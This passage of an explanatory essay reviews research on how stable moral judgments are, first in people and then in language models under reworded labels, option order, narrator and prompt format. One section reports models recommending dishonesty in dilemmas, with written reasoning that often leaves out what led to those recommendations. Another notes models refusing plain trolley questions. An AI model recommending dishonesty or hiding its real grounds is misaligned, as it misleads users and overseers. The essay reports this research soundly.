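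Neither average measures what share of people would change their verdict. If approval rises from 50% in one version to 59% in the other, that share could be anywhere between 9% and 91%. To narrow that range, researchers have to give both versions to the same people.

### Showing both versions to the same people

McDonald and colleagues found 19 articles with results from such within-subject designs, and the average effect was d = 0.67. This d is the average change divided by how much the changes vary from person to person. When each person sees only one version, d is instead divided by how much the answers vary. The two values are therefore on different scales, and comparing them doesn't show that wording affects people more when they see both versions.

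Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four types of framing effect by giving the same people both framings. They argue that between-subjects experiments alone cannot show how far framing changes moral judgments, for much the same reason that group percentages cannot show how often individuals change their judgments. They conclude that their results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

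A larger experiment, *Fallible but improvable* (2026), asked 1,313 people to rate five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. Participants gave the two cases different ratings in 62% of the pairs. Even a one-point difference counted, and the average gap across all pairs was only about one point. Many of these people may have given slightly different ratings without changing their minds about whether the action was right.

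The participants then rated the cases again. They eliminated 46% of the inconsistencies, reduced others, left 30% unchanged and made 7% larger. People who saw each pair of cases side by side resolved 52% of their inconsistencies, compared with 38% for those who saw the cases on separate screens again. Another group also saw their earlier ratings and had to say whether these were consistent, but they did not clearly do better than the people who only saw the pairs side by side. Some people recognised an inconsistency but left it in place, and others removed one without acknowledging it.

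So people can correct much of their own inconsistency within a short online session, which a count of first answers does not capture. But more consistent judgments are not necessarily more accurate, and seeing two cases together can itself affect how people judge them. Sager's *Moral preference reversals* reports experiments in which participants judged two actions, killing one person directly to save many and killing one person indirectly to save a few. They rated the direct killing as worse when they judged each action separately, but the indirect killing as worse when they judged the two together. Perhaps the number of people saved carries more weight when participants have another number to compare it with. If so, it is not obvious which way of asking reveals what people really think.

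### Asking the same question again

People also change their answers when the case and its wording stay the same. A within-subject experiment counts these changes along with those due to framing, so its flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often people change their answers to an identical question. A difference between two large groups is less affected, because random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

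The best direct evidence comes from *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022). Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people about six dilemmas, then asked them again six to eight days later. In each dilemma, someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. The dilemmas came in the same order both times. Only the characters' names changed, to make people less likely to recognise the cases.

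On average, 14% of answers moved from one side of the scale to the other. The figure ranged from 8% for a case in which a surgeon could kill one patient for his organs to 20% for a case involving gas. The average reversal covered about three and a half points, so most were not small shifts around the midpoint. A further 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. When 241 participants answered a third time, about a week later, 12% of answers crossed to the other side.

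After a week, 49% of the ratings had changed, counting changes of any size. A large part of the 62% inconsistency reported in *Fallible but improvable* could therefore be ordinary variation in how people use a scale. The two studies used different cases, scales and intervals, so subtracting one figure from the other would be meaningless.

If one judgment in five changes with the frame, everyone might be inconsistent about a fifth of the time, or a fifth of people might be inconsistent all the time. Demaree-Cotton left this question open. For changes over time, at least, the first possibility is closer to the truth. Over the first week, 46% of participants reversed none of their six verdicts, 33% reversed one, 16% reversed two, and only about 5% reversed three or more.

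Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found few signs that participants had thought about the dilemmas during the week and changed their minds for good reasons. A considered change of mind should usually last, but the odds of a reversal in the second week were about five times higher if the participant had already reversed that verdict in the first. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to reverse their verdicts. Only 16% of participants said that reflection or discussion had changed their mind about any dilemma, and they accounted for about a fifth of the reversals.

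Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared dilemmas with two questionnaires about more general moral views and found that people's answers were about equally stable on all three. This suggests that dilemmas don't exaggerate how often people's judgments change, even though each dilemma sets two serious moral considerations against each other. But difficulty does affect stability when researchers vary it within one kind of decision.

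Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in, for example, how many years of life they stood to gain and how long they had been waiting. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, with six comparisons repeated among dozens of others. Boerstler and colleagues analysed the answers of 19 people in one study and 52 in another. In the larger study, people almost never changed their answers on the three easy comparisons, where nearly everyone agreed. On the three controversial ones, they went against their own more frequent choice 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six.

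These percentages measure how often people depart from their usual choice, whereas a flip rate measures how often two of a person's answers to the same question disagree. Someone who chooses patient A eight times out of ten departs from her usual choice 20% of the time, but two of her answers picked at random would disagree 36% of the time, because 16 of the 45 possible pairs contain one answer of each kind. The same reasoning, applied to the averages and spread that Boerstler and colleagues report, gives a flip rate of roughly 20% for the controversial comparisons. This is an imperfect estimate of the noise floor because they also swapped the patients' positions on the screen and reordered the list of features, so some of the changes may be option-order or framing effects.

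Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. On the controversial comparisons, people took longer when they gave their less frequent answer. They were also less consistent when their other choices suggested that they valued the two patients about equally.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Participants departed from their more frequent choice about 6% to 20% of the time, and did so more often when more of the patients' features favored opposite choices. Some participants seemed to rely more and more on the one or two features they considered most important. Others seemed to keep weighing many features, and some of these participants weighted them quite differently from one session to the next.

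People's choices alone don't show whether such changes are improvements. Someone who gradually comes to ignore all but one feature may have worked out what matters to her, or she may be tired from answering sixty questions a session. This is a practical problem for developers who train AI systems on people's moral choices. When Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict each participant's answers, the error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable.

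A person's answer may even change when her moral view does not. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, someone who considers two patients equally deserving of a kidney could choose one on Monday and the other on Tuesday while following the same policy. She has not contradicted herself if she means only that either choice would be acceptable. But her choice still matters to the patients, because it decides who gets the kidney.

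## Experiments that reword moral questions for language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether language models change their moral verdicts when the labels, the order of the options, the narrator of a story or the wording of the question changes. A changed verdict counts more against a model if the edit left the morally relevant facts unchanged, and it is unclear whether some of the edits did.

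### Labels and positions

The self-driving car dilemmas came from a 2024 study by Kazuhiro Takemoto, who adapted them from the Moral Machine, an experiment with human participants. Takemoto reported that most of the language models in the study, like most people, preferred to spare humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Oh and Demberg repeated the test in 2025 with one of those models, Meta's LLaMa2-7B-chat from 2023, and got nearly the same results. When they changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of the model's apparent preferences reversed.

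Both the model and the dilemmas help explain this result. With the new labels, LLaMa2-7B-chat nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. Takemoto's program had also distributed the outcomes unevenly between the two cases. For example, the option that spared the larger group was "Case 1" about three times as often as "Case 2". A model that chose by label alone would therefore have appeared to favour sparing the larger group, and this apparent preference would have reversed if the model had switched to the other label.

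Oh and Demberg balanced the dilemmas and tested more models. One version of OLMo chose "Case 2" 99% of the time. Mistral-7B-Instruct changed its choice in 10% of dilemmas when the labels swapped places but the outcomes didn't, and in 78% when the outcomes swapped places. This looks more like a preference for a position in the list, which would be an option-order effect, than the preference for a label that Oh and Demberg describe.

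The largest of the four models examined in detail, LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct from 2024, was less erratic. One test used dilemmas in which the two groups differed in only one of six main features, such as age or gender. The model was counted as flipping unless it gave the same answer to all three versions of the prompt. Random answers would produce a flip 75% of the time. The model flipped in 16% of choices between humans and pets and 22% of those between more and fewer lives, but in 59% of those between young and old and 70% of those between men and women.

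This model had some fairly stable priorities but was close to guessing about gender. Plenty of people forced to choose between saving a man and saving a woman would also have to guess, and we would not conclude that they cannot reason about morality. Oh and Demberg's conclusion that the models lack this capability fits LLaMa2-7B-chat much better than it fits LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct.

### Whether a model's choices form a ranking

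Reversing the order of two options can also affect whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. Suppose a model judges wounding a bystander worse than betraying an ally, betraying an ally worse than destroying a temple, and destroying a temple worse than wounding a bystander. Someone could defend each judgment separately, but no ranking of the three wrongs fits them all. Judgments are *transitive* if, whenever *x* is judged worse than *y* and *y* worse than *z*, *x* is also judged worse than *z*.

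Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, argue that a model whose choices are not transitive cannot be choosing by how wrong it takes each option to be. Between January and April 2026, they tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. Each question gave one-sentence descriptions of two wrongs and asked which was morally worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical wellbeing, which gives 21 possible pairs. Every model judged all 21 pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, for a total of twelve sets.

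They turned reasoning off, because they wanted the probabilities that the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the first piece of its answer. Reading these probabilities directly also avoids the randomness that comes from sampling an answer. But it leaves the question of what transitivity means when a model favours one option with a probability of, say, 60%. Wasson and colleagues used three definitions, which they call choice models:

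| Choice model | What it requires | Sets that satisfied it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | A single ranking, which the model follows at least 50% of the time for every pair | 36 of 60 |
| High certainty | A single ranking, which the model follows at least 90% of the time for every pair | 8 of 60 |
| General random utility | A collection of rankings, one of which the model draws at random for each choice | 13 of 60 |

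Under the general random utility model, a chooser can be inconsistent overall even though each ranking it draws is consistent. Suppose it draws equally often from the rankings *xyz*, *yzx* and *zxy*, where the first letter is the worst wrong. It will judge *x* worse than *y*, *y* worse than *z*, and *z* worse than *x*, each two-thirds of the time. No single ranking fits these majorities, so the choices fail the weak utility test.

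The random utility test still rules some patterns out. Write *P*(*x*, *y*) for the probability of judging *x* worse than *y*. The rankings that place *x* above *y* and those that place *y* above *z* must overlap by at least *P*(*x*, *y*) + *P*(*y*, *z*) − 1, and every ranking in the overlap places *x* above *z*. Therefore:

*P*(*x*, *z*) ≥ *P*(*x*, *y*) + *P*(*y*, *z*) − 1

To pass this test, a model that always judges *x* worse than *y* and *y* worse than *z* must also always judge *x* worse than *z*. If it judged *x* worse than *z* only half the time, it would fail this test but pass the weak utility test. With seven options, there are more conditions of this kind.

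The 36 passes out of 60 are far more than chance would produce, though Wasson and colleagues emphasise the failures. There are 2²¹ (about two million) ways to choose a winner in each of 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them match a ranking of the seven principles. Someone tossing a coin for each pair would therefore pass the weak utility test about once in 400 attempts.

However, the order of the options mattered a great deal. The five models and six levels of severity give 30 comparisons between one order and its reverse. In 26 of them, reversing the options changed the ranking or, where there was no ranking, the places where transitivity failed. This count includes very small changes, since two neighbouring principles can trade places when a single probability moves from 51% to 49%. In eight of the 30, the choices passed the weak utility test in one order but not the other.

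In one of Grok's sets, violations of physical care went from the worst of the seven to the second least bad, and most of the ranking reversed. This would be expected if Grok was mostly choosing by position. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, with no change at three of the six levels of severity.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all twelve sets, four of the five models passed both the weak utility and the random utility tests. All four ranked violations of physical care as worst and disloyalty as least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking in any single set, and Wasson and colleagues call the apparent agreement an artefact of averaging. It could also reflect a real but weak tendency, since averaging over both orders cancels a preference for one position. But a user normally sees a model's answer to only one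 version of a question.

### Retelling an everyday conflict

Descriptions of everyday conflicts can be reworded more naturally than a choice between two labelled options. Van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 on r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They gave the posts to four models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Each model had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or say that it could not give a verdict.

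Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then edited the posts in eleven ways. Two people checked 100 of the edited posts and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared each model's verdict on an edited post with its most common verdict in three runs of the original.

| Kind of edit | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Adding that the weather was unusually warm | 7.5% |
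| Persuasion | Adding "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Point of view | Changing "I" to "the main person" | 24.3% |

The surface edits added, removed or changed a detail that was supposed to be irrelevant. Their flip rate was about the same as the noise floor, which averaged 8.3% and ranged from 4% for GPT-4.1 to 13% for DeepSeek V3. The edits therefore had little effect overall, although GPT-4.1's verdicts flipped at nearly twice the rate of its own noise floor. A few of the details may have been relevant. In a post about body image, deleting the sentence that gave the narrator's height and weight changed the verdicts of at least three of the four models.

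The persuasion edits added new information, so some of the changes in judgment may have been correct. If the narrator admits "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", the reader learns something about the narrator's conduct. Other people's opinions are also evidence, though weaker.

A change of verdict is harder to justify when it results from the narrator's claim to be innocent. In one post, a man tries to talk his girlfriend out of a cup of caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her severely anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one, but three blamed him when the edit replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". He treated his girlfriend the same way in both versions, though a human reader might also suspect that a defensive narrator is leaving something out. Across all the posts, such claims made the models slightly more likely to blame the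 narrator.

Changes in point of view had by far the largest effect. Rewriting the post in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, and keeping the first person but removing the forum's slang changed 21.3%. An action does not become better or worse because somebody else describes it, but the narrator can matter as a source of evidence, since we may reasonably distrust someone's account of their own quarrel and accept a neutral report.

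The rewriting also changed more than the grammar. In one post, "my ex" became "their partner", and "Am I the asshole?" became "Am I at fault?", although a person can be at fault without being an asshole. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that changing the point of view can affect how deliberate an action seems. They also adapted their instructions to the story's format, which can itself affect verdicts. So 24.3% probably overstates how often irrelevant changes in the telling altered the verdict.

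Large and small changes also count equally in these figures. A switch from blaming the narrator to blaming everyone counts as a flip, even though the narrator is at fault either way. Across all the edits, 12.4% of verdicts changed, and 58% of these changes (about 7% of all verdicts) reversed the answer to whether the narrator was to blame. Flips were roughly twice as likely on posts where the model's answers had varied most across repeated runs of the identical text. People in the kidney experiments by Boerstler and colleagues likewise changed their minds mostly about the controversial choices.

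### Changing the way of asking

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's standard prompt told models to give a verdict and then explain it. They also tried asking for the explanation first, and moving the standard instructions into the *system prompt*, where a developer tells a model how to behave before the user's first message. On a sample of 1,200 original and edited posts, the verdicts from the three versions agreed only 67.6% of the time. On the 100 unedited posts in the sample, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions changed 22.5%.

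When a model has to explain first, its explanation becomes part of the text from which it produces the verdict. A person who changed her verdict after having to explain it might be reasoning well. A change caused by moving the instructions can't be defended this way, because the move adds no information about the conflict and no opportunity to think about it. Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

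Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that how the question is asked affects verdicts more than any edit to the story does. But the comparison is uneven, because they chose the smaller sample to contain equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. In the full collection, 56% of verdicts blamed the other party, and these were much more stable than the rest. The smaller sample therefore had a larger share of posts on which a model was likely to change its verdict for any reason.

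The researchers also gave the models posts with no instructions. The models tended to respond with support and practical advice. They blamed the narrator in 9% of cases, compared with 38% under the standard prompt, and gave no verdict in 21% of cases where the post was unedited. A person might also be gentler with a friend who wants advice than with a stranger who asks for a ruling, so the models may not have changed their view of who was to blame.

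Refusals also complicate experiments with the trolley problem. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's o1-mini, a *reasoning model* (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers), was more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person to save five. They asked, "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", and a similar question about Push. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the experiment in March 2026 with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, then asked every model four versions of the question, 100 times each. The table shows how often the models answered "Yes".

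| Case and model | Original question | "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | Case described in full | "Is it morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| Switch, GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Switch, o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Switch, o3 | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Push, GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Push, GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
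| Push, o3-mini | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| Push, o3 | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

GPT-4o refused to answer or gave no clear answer in 69% of runs on the original Switch question, so its jump from 14% to 100% was not a complete reversal. Himmelreich attributes these non-answers to safety training that makes the model tend to avoid telling a user what to do. On the two versions that avoided this problem, when the model gave a clear answer, it almost always approved of pulling the lever.

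The four versions are also not all equivalent. It can be permissible to do something that you are not obliged to do, and Thomson argues only that the bystander *may* throw the switch. GPT-4o-mini therefore did not strictly contradict itself when it denied that the user should push the man but called it permissible. Its answers are still suspect, because on Switch it kept answering "Yes" even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No", which suggests a yes-no bias. A model that answers "Yes" whatever the question will look perfectly consistent in most tests of rewording, so a low flip rate is not enough to show that a model's answers depend on the case.

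Himmelreich found by accident that GPT-4o's answers could change between sessions even when they were stable within each one. On 5 March, the model answered "Yes" to the original question about Switch in 30% of 1,000 runs. Nine days later, the same version of the model answered "Yes" to the same question in 14% of 100 runs. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed the software around the model, such as its safety filters. An experimenter who measured the noise floor in a single session would miss such changes, and could mistake them for an effect of wording if the two versions of a case ran on different days.

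### Presenting a policy as new or existing

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested a framing effect with more practical importance in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). *Status quo bias* is a preference for whatever is already in place. In one prompt, described in *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) on the science news site ScholarPeer, a political staffer asked whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot said no. When the staffer instead asked whether to repeal an existing rule with the same tradeoff, it said to keep the rule.

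Wynes, Shah and Milardović wrote 24 such scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. They presented each combination once as a new policy and once as an existing one, which made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the chatbots supported existing plans 70% and new ones 34% of the time. The framing must therefore have changed the advice in at least 36% of the pairs. According to ScholarPeer, the chatbots differed little from one another, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

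Whether a policy already exists matters more than how an option is labelled. Repealing a rule can be disruptive, and people may have made plans that depend on it. An adviser might also assume that somebody had good reasons for introducing it. These considerations could justify some preference for keeping a policy, particularly when the arguments on each side are close. A useful follow-up experiment would ask the chatbots to set these considerations aside. If they still gave the same advice, the considerations would be a poor explanation for it.

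### Keeping earlier decisions in the conversation

None of these experiments tests for a case-order effect, because the models judged each case without judging another first. Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*, come closer by having models make a series of decisions. They gave eleven models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several Llama and Qwen models, text versions of an experiment in which people could keep money or spend it to reduce another person's electric shocks. The models kept an average of £0.36 when they had to say once what they would do, and £7.28 when they decided round by round how much to spend. Nine of the eleven kept more in the second version, while Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen-Max kept nothing in either.

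This is a large change, but the earlier decisions may not have caused it. The question also changed, from "What would you choose to do?", which can be answered with a principle, to "How much do you choose to spend this trial?", which requires a sum of money. Zhang and colleagues also did not reverse the order of any cases, so the result cannot show whether one moral judgment influences the next, as judging Push influences people's view of Switch. It does show that a model's single answer about what it would do can poorly predict what it does over many rounds.

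In another version, the text described how the other person's hand moved after each shock. The average amount kept fell to £4.86, and the drop was statistically significant for four of the models. If the description made the harm clearer, the models were responding to something morally relevant. But they already had information on how spending affected the shocks, so the vivid wording may have caused part of the drop.

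### Reasoning before answering

Writing out its reasoning might help a model recognise that a change in wording is irrelevant. The evidence so far is mixed. The newest reasoning model in the relevant studies is Gemini 3 Flash, so these studies do not show how the leading models of late 2026 behave.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave their sample of 1,200 posts to four reasoning models: o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and a version of Claude with extended thinking. The models' verdicts flipped 19.4% of the time, so reasoning did not eliminate the inconsistency. But most of these models were not in the main experiment, and the result cannot show whether reasoning made any particular model more or less consistent.

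They also looked for places where a model stopped to check its own conclusion. On posts where a model did this under all three ways of asking, its verdicts agreed 38% of the time, compared with 76% on posts where it never did. Different models tended to check themselves on the same posts, so it is more likely that ambiguous conflicts lead to both more checking and more changes of verdict than that checking makes verdicts less stable.

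In Himmelreich's experiment, the two reasoning models gave steady answers to Switch but not to Push. Much of the variation on Push came from refusals. o3-mini refused to answer the original question 86% of the time, but never refused when the prompt described the case. Himmelreich concludes that reasoning made the models' answers to Switch more robust. This is weak evidence for a general effect, because the experiment included only two reasoning models and two non-reasoning models, and one of the non-reasoning models, GPT-4o-mini, was almost as steady as the reasoning models.

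Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on 27 trolley problems and found the reasoning models more decisive. They also told the models to follow various moral theories, such as utilitarianism or an ethics of family loyalty. The answers changed, as they should have, since an instruction to put family first is a reason to answer differently. These changes are therefore little evidence of how the models respond to irrelevant wording.

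Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, made the cleanest comparison in *Think Before You Lie* (2026), testing the same models with and without reasoning. They used dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up. In one, your manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake will cost you a raise. The models included several sizes of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, as well as Olmo 3 and Gemini 3 Flash. They recommended honesty more often after reasoning, and generally more often the longer they reasoned.

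Yuan and colleagues then paraphrased the dilemmas and varied which option came first. Dishonest recommendations flipped much more often than honest ones, whether the models had reasoned briefly or at length. The researchers suggest that a model's internal states are biased towards honesty, so almost any disturbance, including reasoning, tends to push it towards the honest answer.

Part of this difference is arithmetic. Without reasoning, the models favoured honesty about 80% of the time. Suppose a model gives 80 honest answers and 20 dishonest ones, and the totals are the same after paraphrasing. Equal numbers must then have switched in each direction. If eight switched each way, 10% of the honest answers flipped, compared with 40% of the dishonest ones. The rarer answer will have the higher flip rate even if dishonest answers aren't inherently less stable.

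Yuan and colleagues have better evidence for their view that the models drift towards honesty. They interrupted one of the Gemma models after each sentence of its reasoning and recorded which option it favoured. The model favoured the dishonest option for shorter stretches than the honest one, even when its final choice was dishonest. This does not settle whether reasoning lowers the overall flip rate, because a model could become more honest on average and still change its advice when someone rewords the question.

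The written reasoning was also an unreliable guide to the verdict. Yuan and colleagues removed any statement of the final decision from the largest Gemma model's reasoning, then asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict what the model had recommended. It identified 97% of the honest recommendations but only 53% of the dishonest ones, about as good as guessing. Many of the texts read like balanced lists of pros and cons, so the stated reasons often left out whatever led the model to recommend dishonesty.

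## A yes-no bias reported in models but not in people

Most experiments that reword moral questions for models have no human participants, so they cannot show whether people would have done any better. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave people and models the same dilemmas. They found that most of the models were biased towards answering "no", while people were not. This is the clearest claim that models fail in a way people don't. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, has since separated the causes of the bias, and the results change what we can infer from it about the models.

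### People and chatbots on the same dilemmas

In the first of four studies, Cheung and colleagues put 22 dilemmas to a representative US sample of 285 people. They also asked several models either to answer as a person would or to advise someone facing the dilemma. Dolan (2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

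Nine of the dilemmas were collective action problems, which set self-interest against the greater good, such as whether to save water during a drought. The models were more altruistic than people, but this seems to have been largely a preference for changing nothing. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a job that you hate but that helps a lot of people. In problems like this, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required acting, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before.

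The other 13 dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, set costs and benefits against a moral rule. In these, the models usually recommended not acting, and their omission bias was stronger than people's. Dolan reports that this was true whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

However, "no" often means "don't act", so a model that seems to prefer inaction may only prefer the word "no". 404 Media gives the example of a roommate who needs help while you are on an important call. The question could be "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?" or "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" A model that always prefers inaction will answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, while a model that always prefers the word "no" will answer "no" to both, and so recommend staying in the first case and leaving in the second.

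In the second study, with 474 new participants, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas to separate omission bias from a bias towards answering "no". The models' omission bias was again stronger than people's. Unlike people, most of the models also leaned towards "no". An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o was the only model that did not lean this way.

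The third study, with 491 participants, used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts and found the same biases in the models. Each dilemma had a question about doing something and a question about not doing it. According to 404 Media, the bias towards one answer word averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models, so even the least biased model had about twice the human bias.

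### Where the biases come from

A chatbot starts out as a *pretrained* model, which has learned to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Its developers then *fine-tune* it, or train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, so that it behaves as they want. In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned for chat had strong omission and yes-no biases. The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments.

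Cheung and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for chat probably produces both biases. Centaur shows that fine-tuning does not always have this effect. The pretrained model's lack of bias does not show that it judged the dilemmas well, because a model that answered at random would also have no preference for inaction or for "no". The comparison also covers only one family of models. In Himmelreich's trolley experiment, the chatbot GPT-4o-mini seemed to favour "yes", so chat training does not always push models in the same direction.

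Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that this was a paradox, because the companies had been training the models towards what they and their users considered good behaviour. A person who rates a single answer sees only one wording of the question, so either "No, I wouldn't leave the meeting" or "No, I wouldn't stay in the meeting" may seem sensible. The rater would have to see both answers to notice the contradiction.

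### Separating the verdict, the word and the position

Huang accepts that the yes-no bias is real and asks what it consists of. When a model answers "no" to a question ending in "answer yes or no", it rejects what the question proposed, chooses the word "no", and chooses the option printed last. A bias towards any of these would produce the same answer, and repeating the identical question would not distinguish them.

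Huang used twenty dilemmas, nineteen of them word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials, and followed each with one of two questions: "Do you approve?" or "Do you oppose?" the action. Let *p*₊ be the probability that the model favours the action when the question is whether it approves, so that "yes" is the favourable answer. Let *p*₋ be the probability that it favours the action when the question is whether it opposes, so that "no" is the favourable answer. Then:

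*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

*b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋

The first quantity, *z*, is the model's *stance*. It runs from −1, when the model always rejects the action, to +1, when the model always favours it. The second, *b*, is the effect of the question's form. It is zero when the form makes no difference and negative when the model leans towards "no".

Suppose a model answers "yes" 20% of the time when asked whether it approves of an action, and "no" 90% of the time when asked whether it opposes it. *p*₊ is then 0.2 and *p*₋ is 0.9, which gives a stance of 0.1 and a pull of −0.7. The model is close to neutral, but it answers "no" 85% of the time on average across the two questions. Someone who asked only the first question would think it was firmly against the action, and someone who asked only the second would think it was firmly in favour.

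A strong pull also limits how strong a stance the answers can show. Since *p*₊ and *p*₋ must lie between 0 and 1, the sizes of *z* and *b* cannot add up to more than 1. If the pull is −0.7, the stance in those answers must be between −0.3 and +0.3, even if the model would condemn or support the action more strongly when asked in another way.

Huang also ended some prompts with "yes or no" and others with "no or yes", to separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position. A bias towards the word "no" is the same in both orders, but a bias towards the last option favours "no" when the order is "yes or no" and "yes" when it is reversed. The average of the two values of *b* is therefore the bias due to the word, and half the difference between them is the bias due to position.

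The bias could still be towards the word "no" or towards the negative verdict it expresses. Huang separated the two by using arbitrary labels for the answers. One prompt might use "A" for yes and "B" for no, and another might swap them. A model that favours whichever letter means no has a bias towards the negative verdict, while one that favours "B" regardless of its meaning has a bias towards the letter.

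### One model that favoured a word and another that favoured a verdict

In the first version of the study, from July 2026, only the Claude models had a substantial pull towards "no" (−0.86 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.32 for Claude Sonnet 4.6). GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models were within 0.04 of zero. With arbitrary letters as answers, none of these models had more than a negligible pull towards a verdict, although the estimate for Haiku was imprecise. Huang concluded that the models "are not drawn toward rejecting".

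The revised version covers about 1.35 million answers from ten models with different amounts of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off had the largest pull, at −0.91. It answered "no" about 95% of the time, averaged over questions about whether it approved and whether it opposed. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of the pull, and its position after "yes" accounted for −0.21. The pull should therefore shrink to about −0.49 when "no" comes first, which is still very large.

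Almost none of this was a pull towards rejecting the proposal. When Huang replaced the words with letters, Sonnet 4.5's pull towards a verdict was only +0.04, but it now had a pull of about 0.40 towards the letter "B". With the numbers 1 and 2, its pull towards a verdict was −0.13. The study has 1.35 million answers in total, but the estimates with letters are less secure because Sonnet 4.5 gave enough usable answers on only 11 dilemmas.

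GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had the opposite problem. Its answers to ordinary yes-no questions looked unbiased, with a pull of −0.03 once Huang had balanced the order. When letters stood for yes and no, it had a pull of +0.42 towards yes, choosing that letter about 71% of the time. It therefore tended to say yes both to approving of an action and to opposing it. Numbers and plus and minus signs gave similar results. If the same tendency is present when the answers are words, a pull towards the word "no" must be cancelling it out.

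Like Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini had pulls towards the affirmative verdict, of +0.26 and +0.22, when they answered with letters and without reasoning. The conclusion from July therefore holds for the models Huang tested then, but not for leading models in general. The verdict pulls that did appear were towards agreeing with the question, the reverse of the bias that Cheung and colleagues found.

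### Whether "approve" and "oppose" are opposites

Someone with no view about an action can consistently answer "no" both when asked whether she approves of it and when asked whether she opposes it. Huang acknowledges that yes-no answers alone cannot fully rule out this kind of neutrality in the models. But when the models could answer in their own words, they committed to one course of action in almost all of their answers. And if Sonnet 4.5 had been neutral, changing the answer options from words to letters should not have removed its preference for the negative verdict.

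Huang also tested three models with questions closer to those of Cheung and colleagues. These prompts asked about either one course of action or its alternative, as in the two questions about the roommate, instead of swapping one verb for another. Answering "no" to both is hard to justify as neutrality, because the person in the dilemma has to do one or the other. Sonnet 4.5's pull grew slightly, from −0.91 to −0.96, and Haiku 4.5's grew from −0.74 to −0.94. The bias that Cheung and colleagues reported is therefore still very strong in some models released after the ones they tested.

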